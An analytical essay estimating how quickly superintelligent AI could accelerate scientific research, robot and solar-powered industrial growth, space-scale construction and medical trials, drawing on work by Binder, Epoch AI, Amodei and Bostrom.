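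In their conservative projection, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI's work on AI doesn't start a feedback loop. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage of the paper gives ten billion-fold, which doesn't fit the fivefold rate.) They calculate that this would bring over three hundred years of progress. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, more than ten thousand times the required growth in effort brings only about three times the progress.

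The projection also allows for researchers duplicating much of each other's work. If four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, the simplified model requires effort to grow about 25,000-fold, still far less than ten-million-fold.

Experiments are a more serious difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by requiring research effort to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. This assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. By the partial speed-up formula, a century of work fits into a decade only if p is at least 0.9, so AI would have to cut the time spent waiting to ten years or less. If 30% of the century's work is waiting that AI can't shorten, the work will take at least thirty years, however many AI researchers there are.

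There are good reasons to expect less waiting. With so much cheap AI thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. People would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories, and later to staff them with robots.

They also argue that the average pace matters, so not every field has to speed up. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, they write, enough progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could amount to a century's worth. This may be right about the average, but it wouldn't help someone who wants AI to end ageing. Each of humanity's possible final goals depends on particular fields, and some of those may be slow.

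### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI made its most impressive discoveries of 2026 in fields where results can be checked quickly. By September it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

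Theoretical physics can move just as quickly when it needs no new measurements. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old subfield that physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed to need too much computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude did it within about a month. The calculation concerns particle collisions in a simplified theory that doesn't describe the real world, so checking it doesn't require a collider. Kelly was too pessimistic if he meant that cleverer physicists could discover nothing without new data. They can discover what existing theories imply, though they would still need experiments to find out which theory is true.

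Progress in the laboratory has been much slower. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that machines can still automate only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

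Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 gets about 21% more done per hour. But 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, and checking takes a quarter of them, the gain falls to about 15%.

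About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Some 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. We would expect this if thinking got faster and testing didn't. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls the testing of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

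The survey is only moderate evidence because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. The backlog might also have grown because AI suggests many ideas that aren't worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, acknowledges in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that it didn't examine the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. He expects AI to help scientists choose which ones to test, for instance by scoring their novelty, feasibility and expected value. That would shorten the wait, just as cutting twelve experiments to six would. However, about half of the scientists said AI was encouraging them to pick safer projects, which are less likely to lead to radically new technology.

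Codreanu expects the fastest progress in fields where researchers can do everything, including the testing, on a computer. *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, estimates the possible gains in such fields by combining an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles in the model with current AI, and grows up to 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every step that isn't physical. The economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. By the partial speed-up formula, a limit of 16 means that about 6% of the work stays as slow as before. In that scenario, researchers could do a century's work in a decade in computer science, but not in a field where experiments take 30% of the time.

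Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists who responded to their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study covered people enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and more than half of the average scientist's research messages were about reading and writing. Doing those tasks faster could speed up discovery, as the respondents expected, without making it anywhere near ten times faster.

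### Estimating one technology at a time

Even a reliable forecast of the average speed-up wouldn't show when a particular technology will exist, because some technologies are much harder to build than others. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI argues that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult specific technologies are. One of its examples is Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would produce AIs far better than human experts, but is less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main reason we don't have such spacecraft.

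It proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. An example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how capable and fast they are, and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

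For a technology that needs many prototypes, a first estimate of development time could simply multiply the number of prototypes that must be built in sequence by the time it takes to build and test each one. If engineers need forty prototypes and each takes three months, the work takes ten years even if thinking takes no time, so faster thinking alone wouldn't help. An AI that learned four times as much from each prototype might need only ten, and would finish in two and a half years.

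Some critics object that people have already done this kind of work. Epoch AI replies that most of it is about other questions, such as economic growth, and may not help much in predicting when a specific technology will arrive. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, but this shows only that some physical things can multiply quickly. The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers use known physics to work out a detailed design for a future technology. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, started from a probe design published in the 1980s and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Studies like theirs don't usually specify what AI would contribute. Epoch AI could think of only one public exception, Damon Binder's analysis of how quickly robots could expand solar power.

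Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates by citing cases where they worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder couldn't. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI admits that it chose successes, and that a list including every failure might look much worse.

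Tsiolkovsky's case also supports Kelly. The first rocket reached space 41 years after his calculation, after engineers had developed pumps, cooling and guidance and many rockets had failed. Some of that time went to thinking and waiting for funding, so a superintelligence could surely have shortened it. It might have needed twenty years or two, depending on how many of the failures it would still have had to learn from.

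Epoch AI also considers the worry that people can't predict what a superintelligence will do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. It suggests estimating what weaker AI could do instead. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could surely do it too. This method is better at showing that a technology could come soon than at ruling it out, because a superintelligence might find a shorter route even if the expert-level AIs would need fifty years. A fifty-year estimate would still be useful, because anyone who expected the technology sooner would have to explain which experiments a superintelligence could skip.

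## Building factories, energy supply and spacecraft at scale

A working prototype of a solar cell or a spacecraft changes little until factories can make it in large numbers. New factories need workers, who can't be manufactured, and this is one reason industry grows slowly today. Robots able to do all the work would remove that limit. They could build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories, until materials, energy or room ran short. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion. Its pace depends on the doubling time, which is how long the robots and factories take to double in number.

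Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect industrial growth to speed up in stages. At first, AI directs human workers, and physical output grows perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and robot factories using today's technology copy themselves about once a year. Eventually nanotechnology might produce machines that copy themselves in days or weeks, though Davidson and Hadshar call this very speculative.

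### One doubling a year

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure for robot factories from government statistics. The United States publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Binder replaced the human workers in these tables with robots and chips, and assumed that industry reinvests all its output. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He found that with 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years when the time needed to build factories is included.

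This is so much faster than today's growth because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. One that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

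The first doubling would be slower because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. But investors would have a strong reason to pay for the expansion. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

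Some jobs may stay hard to automate for a long time, but Binder thinks this matters less than it seems. If people still have to do one task in twenty, everyone can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold (more than four doublings) before it needs more workers.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026) base their estimate on factories and components instead of national accounts. The world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The estimate assumes ordinary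 human managers run the expansion and leaves out most of what robots could do to help build robots.

Wartime production shows that physical industries can grow at such rates. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. However, governments achieved this growth by diverting factories and workers from other products, while Binder's economy has to expand nearly everything at once.

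Binder's calculation gives the fastest pace that the machinery allows and is not a forecast of the actual pace. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says almost nothing about how likely it is.

### A solar panel for one year

Energy would limit a solar-powered version of this economy more than anything else, because today's panels take so much energy to make. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, the energy supply would take at least about a week to double. Today's utility-scale solar panels have an energy payback time of about a year.

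In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder designs a system to make this time as short as possible. Most of an ordinary solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year, since by then it will be a small part of the total. Binder's panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers spread over fields. Robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

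A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. With cables, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line included, this takes ten days. The smelters, factories and vehicles that make all this also take energy to build, and work on them has to start before the power arrives. Taking this into account, Binder calculates that the energy supply could double every 16 days. Different versions of his calculation give doubling times from about ten days to a month, even with a delay of up to twelve days at each link in the supply chain.

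Nobody has yet deployed these solar cells at scale, and researchers have shown that one of the battery's catalysts lasts hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, to estimate the lightest possible factory for each step. But errors about individual components probably wouldn't change the result from weeks to years, because the energy needed is spread across many components.

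The rest of industry limits growth more than the energy system does. In a version of the American tables where factories run at an emergency pace, the economy can double every seven months at best. Making energy free shortens that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck. To double the whole economy in weeks, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, robots and chip factories as drastically as Binder redesigned the solar panel. He expects mining and smelting to cause little trouble but thinks chips, robots and vehicles might, because their supply chains are much longer.

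### What algae can't build

Living things copy themselves much faster than this. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's article suggested breeding huge numbers of small creatures as prolific as fruit flies and merging them into large biological robots that could build ordinary factories.

But a fly's food contains energy that plants have already captured, so a population of flies doesn't have to build its own power supply. Algae do capture sunlight, but as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances. An economy needs to do all three. Each alga also makes nearly all its own parts from simple chemicals, whereas a robot contains motors, gears and chips from many different factories, and those factories have to multiply too.

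Nanotechnology might combine the strengths of both, but Binder finds it wouldn't escape the main constraints. The strength of chemical bonds would still limit batteries, and the conductivity of metals would still limit power lines. Only an economy that did everything locally, without storing energy or moving it far, might double its energy supply in several days.

### Forty-four doublings

The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 19 trillion times as much. Since 2⁴⁴ is about 18 trillion, energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, three years and eight months at one a month, and under two years at one every 16 days.

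Only the first few of those doublings could happen on Earth's surface. Binder calculates that covering all the land with his panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. At one doubling a month, the land would be full within nine months. Some materials would run short sooner. At 100 terawatts, between the second and third doublings, the panels would use up today's known reserves of iodine. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it would cost more.

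The other 36 doublings would have to take place in space, where nobody has yet built a factory. Machines there would have to mine asteroids or planets without air or rivers to carry away heat, and spare parts might be months away. The doubling time for film that robots staple to a field is therefore weak evidence of how fast machines could multiply in space.

Material abundance would require far less growth than capturing the Sun's output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. At one doubling a year, plus several years to get started, this would take about a decade after full automation. The claim that superintelligence would quickly achieve humanity's ultimate goals is therefore much more plausible for abundance, which requires only the kind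 of growth for which Binder has data.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could capture the Sun's entire energy output and use it to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the old puzzle of why we see no aliens. If travel between galaxies is fairly easy, civilisations from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now.

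Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part of each probe that copies itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. They note that an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak. The replicator has to slow down on arrival, so it also needs a rocket. A 15-tonne probe with a fusion rocket could travel at 80% of the speed of light. Magnetic guns or similar launchers near the Sun would supply the initial speed, so the probe wouldn't have to carry fuel to accelerate.

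Sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could supply this in six hours, allowing for losses. This assumes the 30-gram replicator. With the 500-tonne replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg also consider, based on a detailed design from 1980, the same launch takes 11,400 years.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines build the swarm by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, use a tenth of the energy to launch material into space, and turn half of that material into new collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Allowing five years to process each load and put it in place, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four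 years.

A simplified calculation shows why the process is so quick. On their figures, one square kilometre of panels yields enough energy in five years to lift the material for about 670 more. Six rounds of that growth, at five years each, would surround the Sun in 30 years. Most of that time comes from the assumed five-year processing delay. If processing took one year, each round would multiply the area only about 130-fold, but eight rounds would be enough, and they would take eight years.

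Heat is a serious problem for this timetable. Removing most of Mercury in four years requires around 10²³ watts at the planet. If even a tenth of that became heat there, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away, and no machine could work on it. A lighter swarm would avoid much of the difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collectors half a millimetre thick in their calculations, but they expect the real ones to be films about 500 times thinner on a frame of struts. With a light enough frame, builders might need 1% of Mercury or less.

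The 31 years also begin only after the hardest inventions have been made. Armstrong and Sandberg take AI and self-copying machines as given, calling them plausible "over the next few millennia", and assume that machines can automate any task people can do. Superintelligence would supply the AI and might soon invent the self-copying machines. Their calculation is good evidence that the energy and raw materials exist, but little evidence of when anyone could start. Even after launch, probes to the most distant galaxies would travel for billions of years.

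### Boats, permits and broken parts

People who make physical things for a living often find such plans absurd. George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, runs a company that ships a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he complains about suppliers who send the wrong part and parts that fail after 20 minutes or warp in the oven. Making a chip takes three months and shipping goods from China by boat takes three weeks, and human slowness causes little of either delay. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, makes a similar case against scenarios in which machines cover the Earth with factories by 2030. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) argues that hauling so much material takes a long time and that nobody can duplicate global supply chains overnight.

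A production delay matters more when the economy doubles faster. Suppose chips take three months to make. If the economy doubles every year, it will be 19% larger by the time the chips are ready, so chip makers have to start making 19% more chips than customers need today. If it doubles every month, they have to start making eight times as many as customers need today.

| Delay | Growth of the economy meanwhile, if it doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly |
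|---|---|---|
| Three weeks at sea | 1.04 times | 1.6 times |
| Three months to make a chip | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| Nine months to build a factory | 1.7 times | 512 times |
| Two years to build a factory | 4 times | 17 million times |

An economy could therefore double every year even with the delays Hotz describes. To double every month, it would need much faster ways of making chips and building factories. Denain and Rivière report that new factories take as little as six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries, so at least part of the Western delay comes from how people organise the work.

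Shipping by sea is also mostly avoidable, since a manufacturer can put its suppliers next door. Even a superintelligence would need a lot of energy to fly everything instead. By Binder's figures, air freight uses about 160 times as much energy per tonne as a very large container ship. Flying his solar film 10,000 kilometres would take more energy than making it.

A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence to become chips, and some of those steps depend on how fast chemicals react and layers grow. But wafers also spend much of the three months waiting for a free machine. Chip makers already rush urgent batches by moving them to the front of each queue, and with more machines every batch could move that fast. This would cost more per chip but require no new science.

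Other delays are much closer to physical limits. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and decades of engineering have hardly improved on that. Delays from broken parts fall in between. Better inspection and design can prevent many failures, but a new machine will still go wrong in ways its designers didn't expect.

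The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raised a different objection in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). She argued that nobody can increase production of one advanced product without also increasing production of everything that goes into it. Robots need factories, factories need metal, and mining the metal takes more robots. She expected a robot revolution to take decades at best. Binder's method partly answers this objection, because it calculates the growth rate at which every industry produces enough to supply all the others. But the first overall doubling takes several years even in his model, which partly supports her. She also gave examples of delays caused by plans that need approval and tasks that people have to do. CERN spent $20 million and several years on a plan for its next collider before building anything. Governments could shorten such procedures, though they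 may have good reasons to keep them.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are a current example of demand suddenly outrunning factories. AI data centres have bought so many that SK Hynix, one of the largest makers, earned a record $78.3 billion in one quarter. The company still expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In late November the head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said customers were getting about half the memory they asked for. Micron won't begin moving equipment into its new Hiroshima factory until the second half of 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*).

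Two huge new sites in South Korea will take even longer. They will need a decade of continuous work to come fully online, according to Saleem (2026) in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*. These companies have plenty of money, eager customers and access to the AI of 2026, but they still haven't been able to double production in a year.

Part of the reason is that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity can start up, as *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports. Fear of building too much may be another reason. Only three months earlier, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' worries about a surplus. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns of later overcapacity. A company that expects prices to collapse has good reason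 to expand in stages, even if its engineers could build faster.

Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that the company is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, so its customers share the risk of a glut. The contracts make it safer to build factories sooner, but they don't speed up construction. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would have to start with the chips that existing factories could make. It could use better software to get more work out of each chip, and it might help finish the new factories early, but most of the robots that could build them faster would need chips too.

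## Curing disease and ending ageing

Medicine needs far less steel and power than an industrial explosion, but it needs evidence from human bodies, which take time to respond to treatment. Ending disease is still the most concrete of the proposed ultimate goals, because well-known people have predicted when it will happen and death rates would show whether it had.

Amodei predicts that AI will "compress the progress that human biologists would have achieved" in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period begins once AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners exists, which in 2024 he thought might be as early as 2026. He expects AI to make it possible to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. He also considers a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, according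 to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. In January 2025 he told an audience at Davos that doubling the human lifespan might take five to ten years, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

Hassabis told CBS News in 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. According to the introduction to Nickson's (2026) interview with him, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*, he still gave a decade a year later, but for AI to "help cure" every disease. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a slower timetable, with a golden age of discovery following a shakeout of 10 or 15 years.

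The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. His 2024 book put it at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). By October 2025 he was saying that from roughly 2032 "you'll get back an entire year from scientific progress" (MIT News), a date that Business Today (2026) and Ynetnews also give. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months a year for much of the twentieth century, so his forecast requires progress about four times as fast.

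Ending disease and ending ageing are very different goals. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, and removing a quarter of the risk at every age would give each adult the risk of someone about three years younger, so a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average life. To raise life expectancy from 75 to 150 without slowing ageing, death rates would have to fall more than 600-fold at every age. Amodei himself points out that the twentieth century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood.

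### How a medicine reaches patients

Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and then design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or the best existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The figures below are rough averages and vary a lot between diseases.

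| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4–5 years | About half | Most of it |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1–2 years | 70% | Some, by predicting which molecules are toxic |
| Phase 1 | 2 years | 50% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2 | 3–4 years | 30% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 3 | 3–4 years | 60% | Planning, recruitment and analysis |
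| Approval | 1 year | 90% | Paperwork and review |
| Manufacture and delivery | Months to decades | – | Factory design and logistics |

Hassabis told CBS News that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. By the figures above, making the first two stages instantaneous would reduce the total from about 16 years to 10. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9).

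Delivering a treatment to the people who need it can take longer than discovering and testing it. Since 1996, doctors have had drug combinations that control HIV, but the virus still killed about 630,000 people in 2024.

### Rentosertib

The best test so far of what AI does to this timetable is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. One AI program at the company Insilico Medicine identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another designed the molecule, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. AJMC, a healthcare news site, reports that the company had a candidate drug in 18 months. It finished its first human safety tests 30 months after it began searching for a target, a process that typically takes about eight years.

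Since then the drug has moved at an ordinary pace. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reported that Phase 2 began in 2023 with parallel studies in China and the United States. In one trial, 54 patients received one of three doses and 17 received a placebo. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. *AI Meets IPF* calls this the first promising Phase 2a result for a drug whose target and design both came from AI.

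The groups were small, though. Suppose individual patients' results typically vary by 200 millilitres for reasons unrelated to the drug. With 17 or 18 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is then about 130 millilitres either way, which is larger than the 119-millilitre difference in the trial. The Phase 3 trial will have about 320 patients and last 52 weeks. If half the patients get the drug, the margin falls to about 45 millilitres.

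Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient took the drug in September. Each patient's treatment lasts a year, and recruiting patients, analysing the results and winning approval could easily take two or three more, so a rough estimate puts approval three to four years away if the trial succeeds. The drug would then have taken six and a half to seven and a half years from the start of Phase 2 to approval, compared with a typical eight. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug would be the first of its kind if it beat the standard treatment and changed the course of the disease (quoted in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

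The AI that designed rentosertib was far weaker than the AI of late 2026, so the early stages could now go even faster. The later stages could also be shorter, since AI could help speed up everything except the year of treatment.

### Why a treatment for ageing is slow to prove

A drug for lung disease can show a benefit within weeks, but a drug that slows ageing has almost no effect at first. Suppose a treatment halves the speed of ageing. After one year, a treated person's body is half a year younger than it would have been, which lowers the risk of death by about 4%. After ten years it is five years younger, and the risk is 35% lower.

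In people of about 70, of whom 2% die each year, a ten-year trial would need roughly 3,300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect on deaths. A five-year trial would need 27,000, and a one-year trial 3.3 million. Shorter trials need far more people because a smaller share of participants die during the trial and the effect on their death rate is smaller. Enrolling more people can therefore shorten a ten-year trial by some years, but it can't reduce it to a few months.

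A treatment that reversed ageing would be much easier to test. If it quickly gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 50-year-olds, then in a one-year trial of 1,500 people, about 15 people in the untreated half would die, compared with about 3 in the treated half. But a one-year trial would miss side effects that take ten years to appear, such as some cancers.

This supports Amodei's view that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But those trials were also quick because the virus was spreading so fast that one trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months. A trial could not show as quickly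 whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades.

### Can researchers avoid the wait?

Researchers could measure something that changes sooner than the death rate. The rentosertib trials already do this by measuring breathing instead of survival. For ageing, the best-known candidates are "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. But a drug may improve the measurement without improving health. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. An ageing clock could have the same flaw, and checking it against deaths takes years. But once it has passed that check for several treatments, researchers could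 test later ones much faster.

Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, explains that biologists are a long way from this. They often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. A simulation of a patient would have to model such effects correctly for thousands of genes at once. McCarty argues that computation alone can't produce even a simulated cell, because the necessary measurements don't exist yet.

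Some of that work could go much faster. McCarty suggests replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one that divides in under ten, but trials in patients can't be sped up in the same way.

Amodei replies that AI would invent better tools and run experiments as well as analyse data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Cleverer researchers might well have avoided most of that delay. But after scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA wherever they chose, the first medicine based on it still took 11 years to win approval.

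Choosing better candidates might help more than shortening any single stage. If AI raised the pass rate to 90% in each phase and at approval, about 66% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 would reach patients instead of 8%, or roughly eight times as many. Each drug would take as long as before, but a disease for which candidates now fail repeatedly might need only one or two attempts.

Governments could also change the rules, for example by letting doctors prescribe a drug after Phase 2 while a larger trial continues. For rentosertib, this could bring access forward by three or four years. About four in ten drugs that reach Phase 3 fail there, so many patients would take something useless or harmful. Someone with a fatal lung disease might reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy 40-year-old has much more to lose from an anti-ageing drug.

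With all these changes, Amodei's 5 to 10 years looks plausible for strong treatments against many diseases, if the years are counted from when the AI he describes exists. It's much less plausible for every disease, since the hardest ones may need several rounds of trials. Doubling the human lifespan in that time is the least plausible of these forecasts. A treatment that would eventually double lifespan might exist within ten years, but nobody would yet have lived long enough to show that it worked.

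### Bostrom's surgery

The speed of medical progress also affects how much risk people should take to get superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when launching it would be best for people alive today, and compares the launch to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, rejuvenation gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below 97%. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, x would have to be below 33%.

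Waiting for safer AI can be better still. Bostrom calculates that if the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. Past that point, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

These models assume that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread. The same reasoning should apply, at least in part, after the launch.

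His equations are easy to extend. Suppose that after a successful launch people keep dying at today's rate for L years, and only then get the low death rate. The expected value of a successful launch, in discounted years of life, is:

V = (1 − e^(−BL))/B + e^(−BL)/C

B is today's death rate plus the discount rate (0.025 + 0.03), and C is the low death rate plus the discount rate (0.0007 + 0.03). The first term counts the years people live before the treatments arrive, and the second counts the years afterwards for those who survive until then. If p is the initial risk and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for a tenth a year), the best wait is:

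t = (1/r) × ln[p(B + r)/(B − 1/V)]

Setting L = 0 gives Bostrom's own results, shown in the first row below. The other rows apply the same formulas to treatments that arrive later.

| Years from launch to rejuvenation | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
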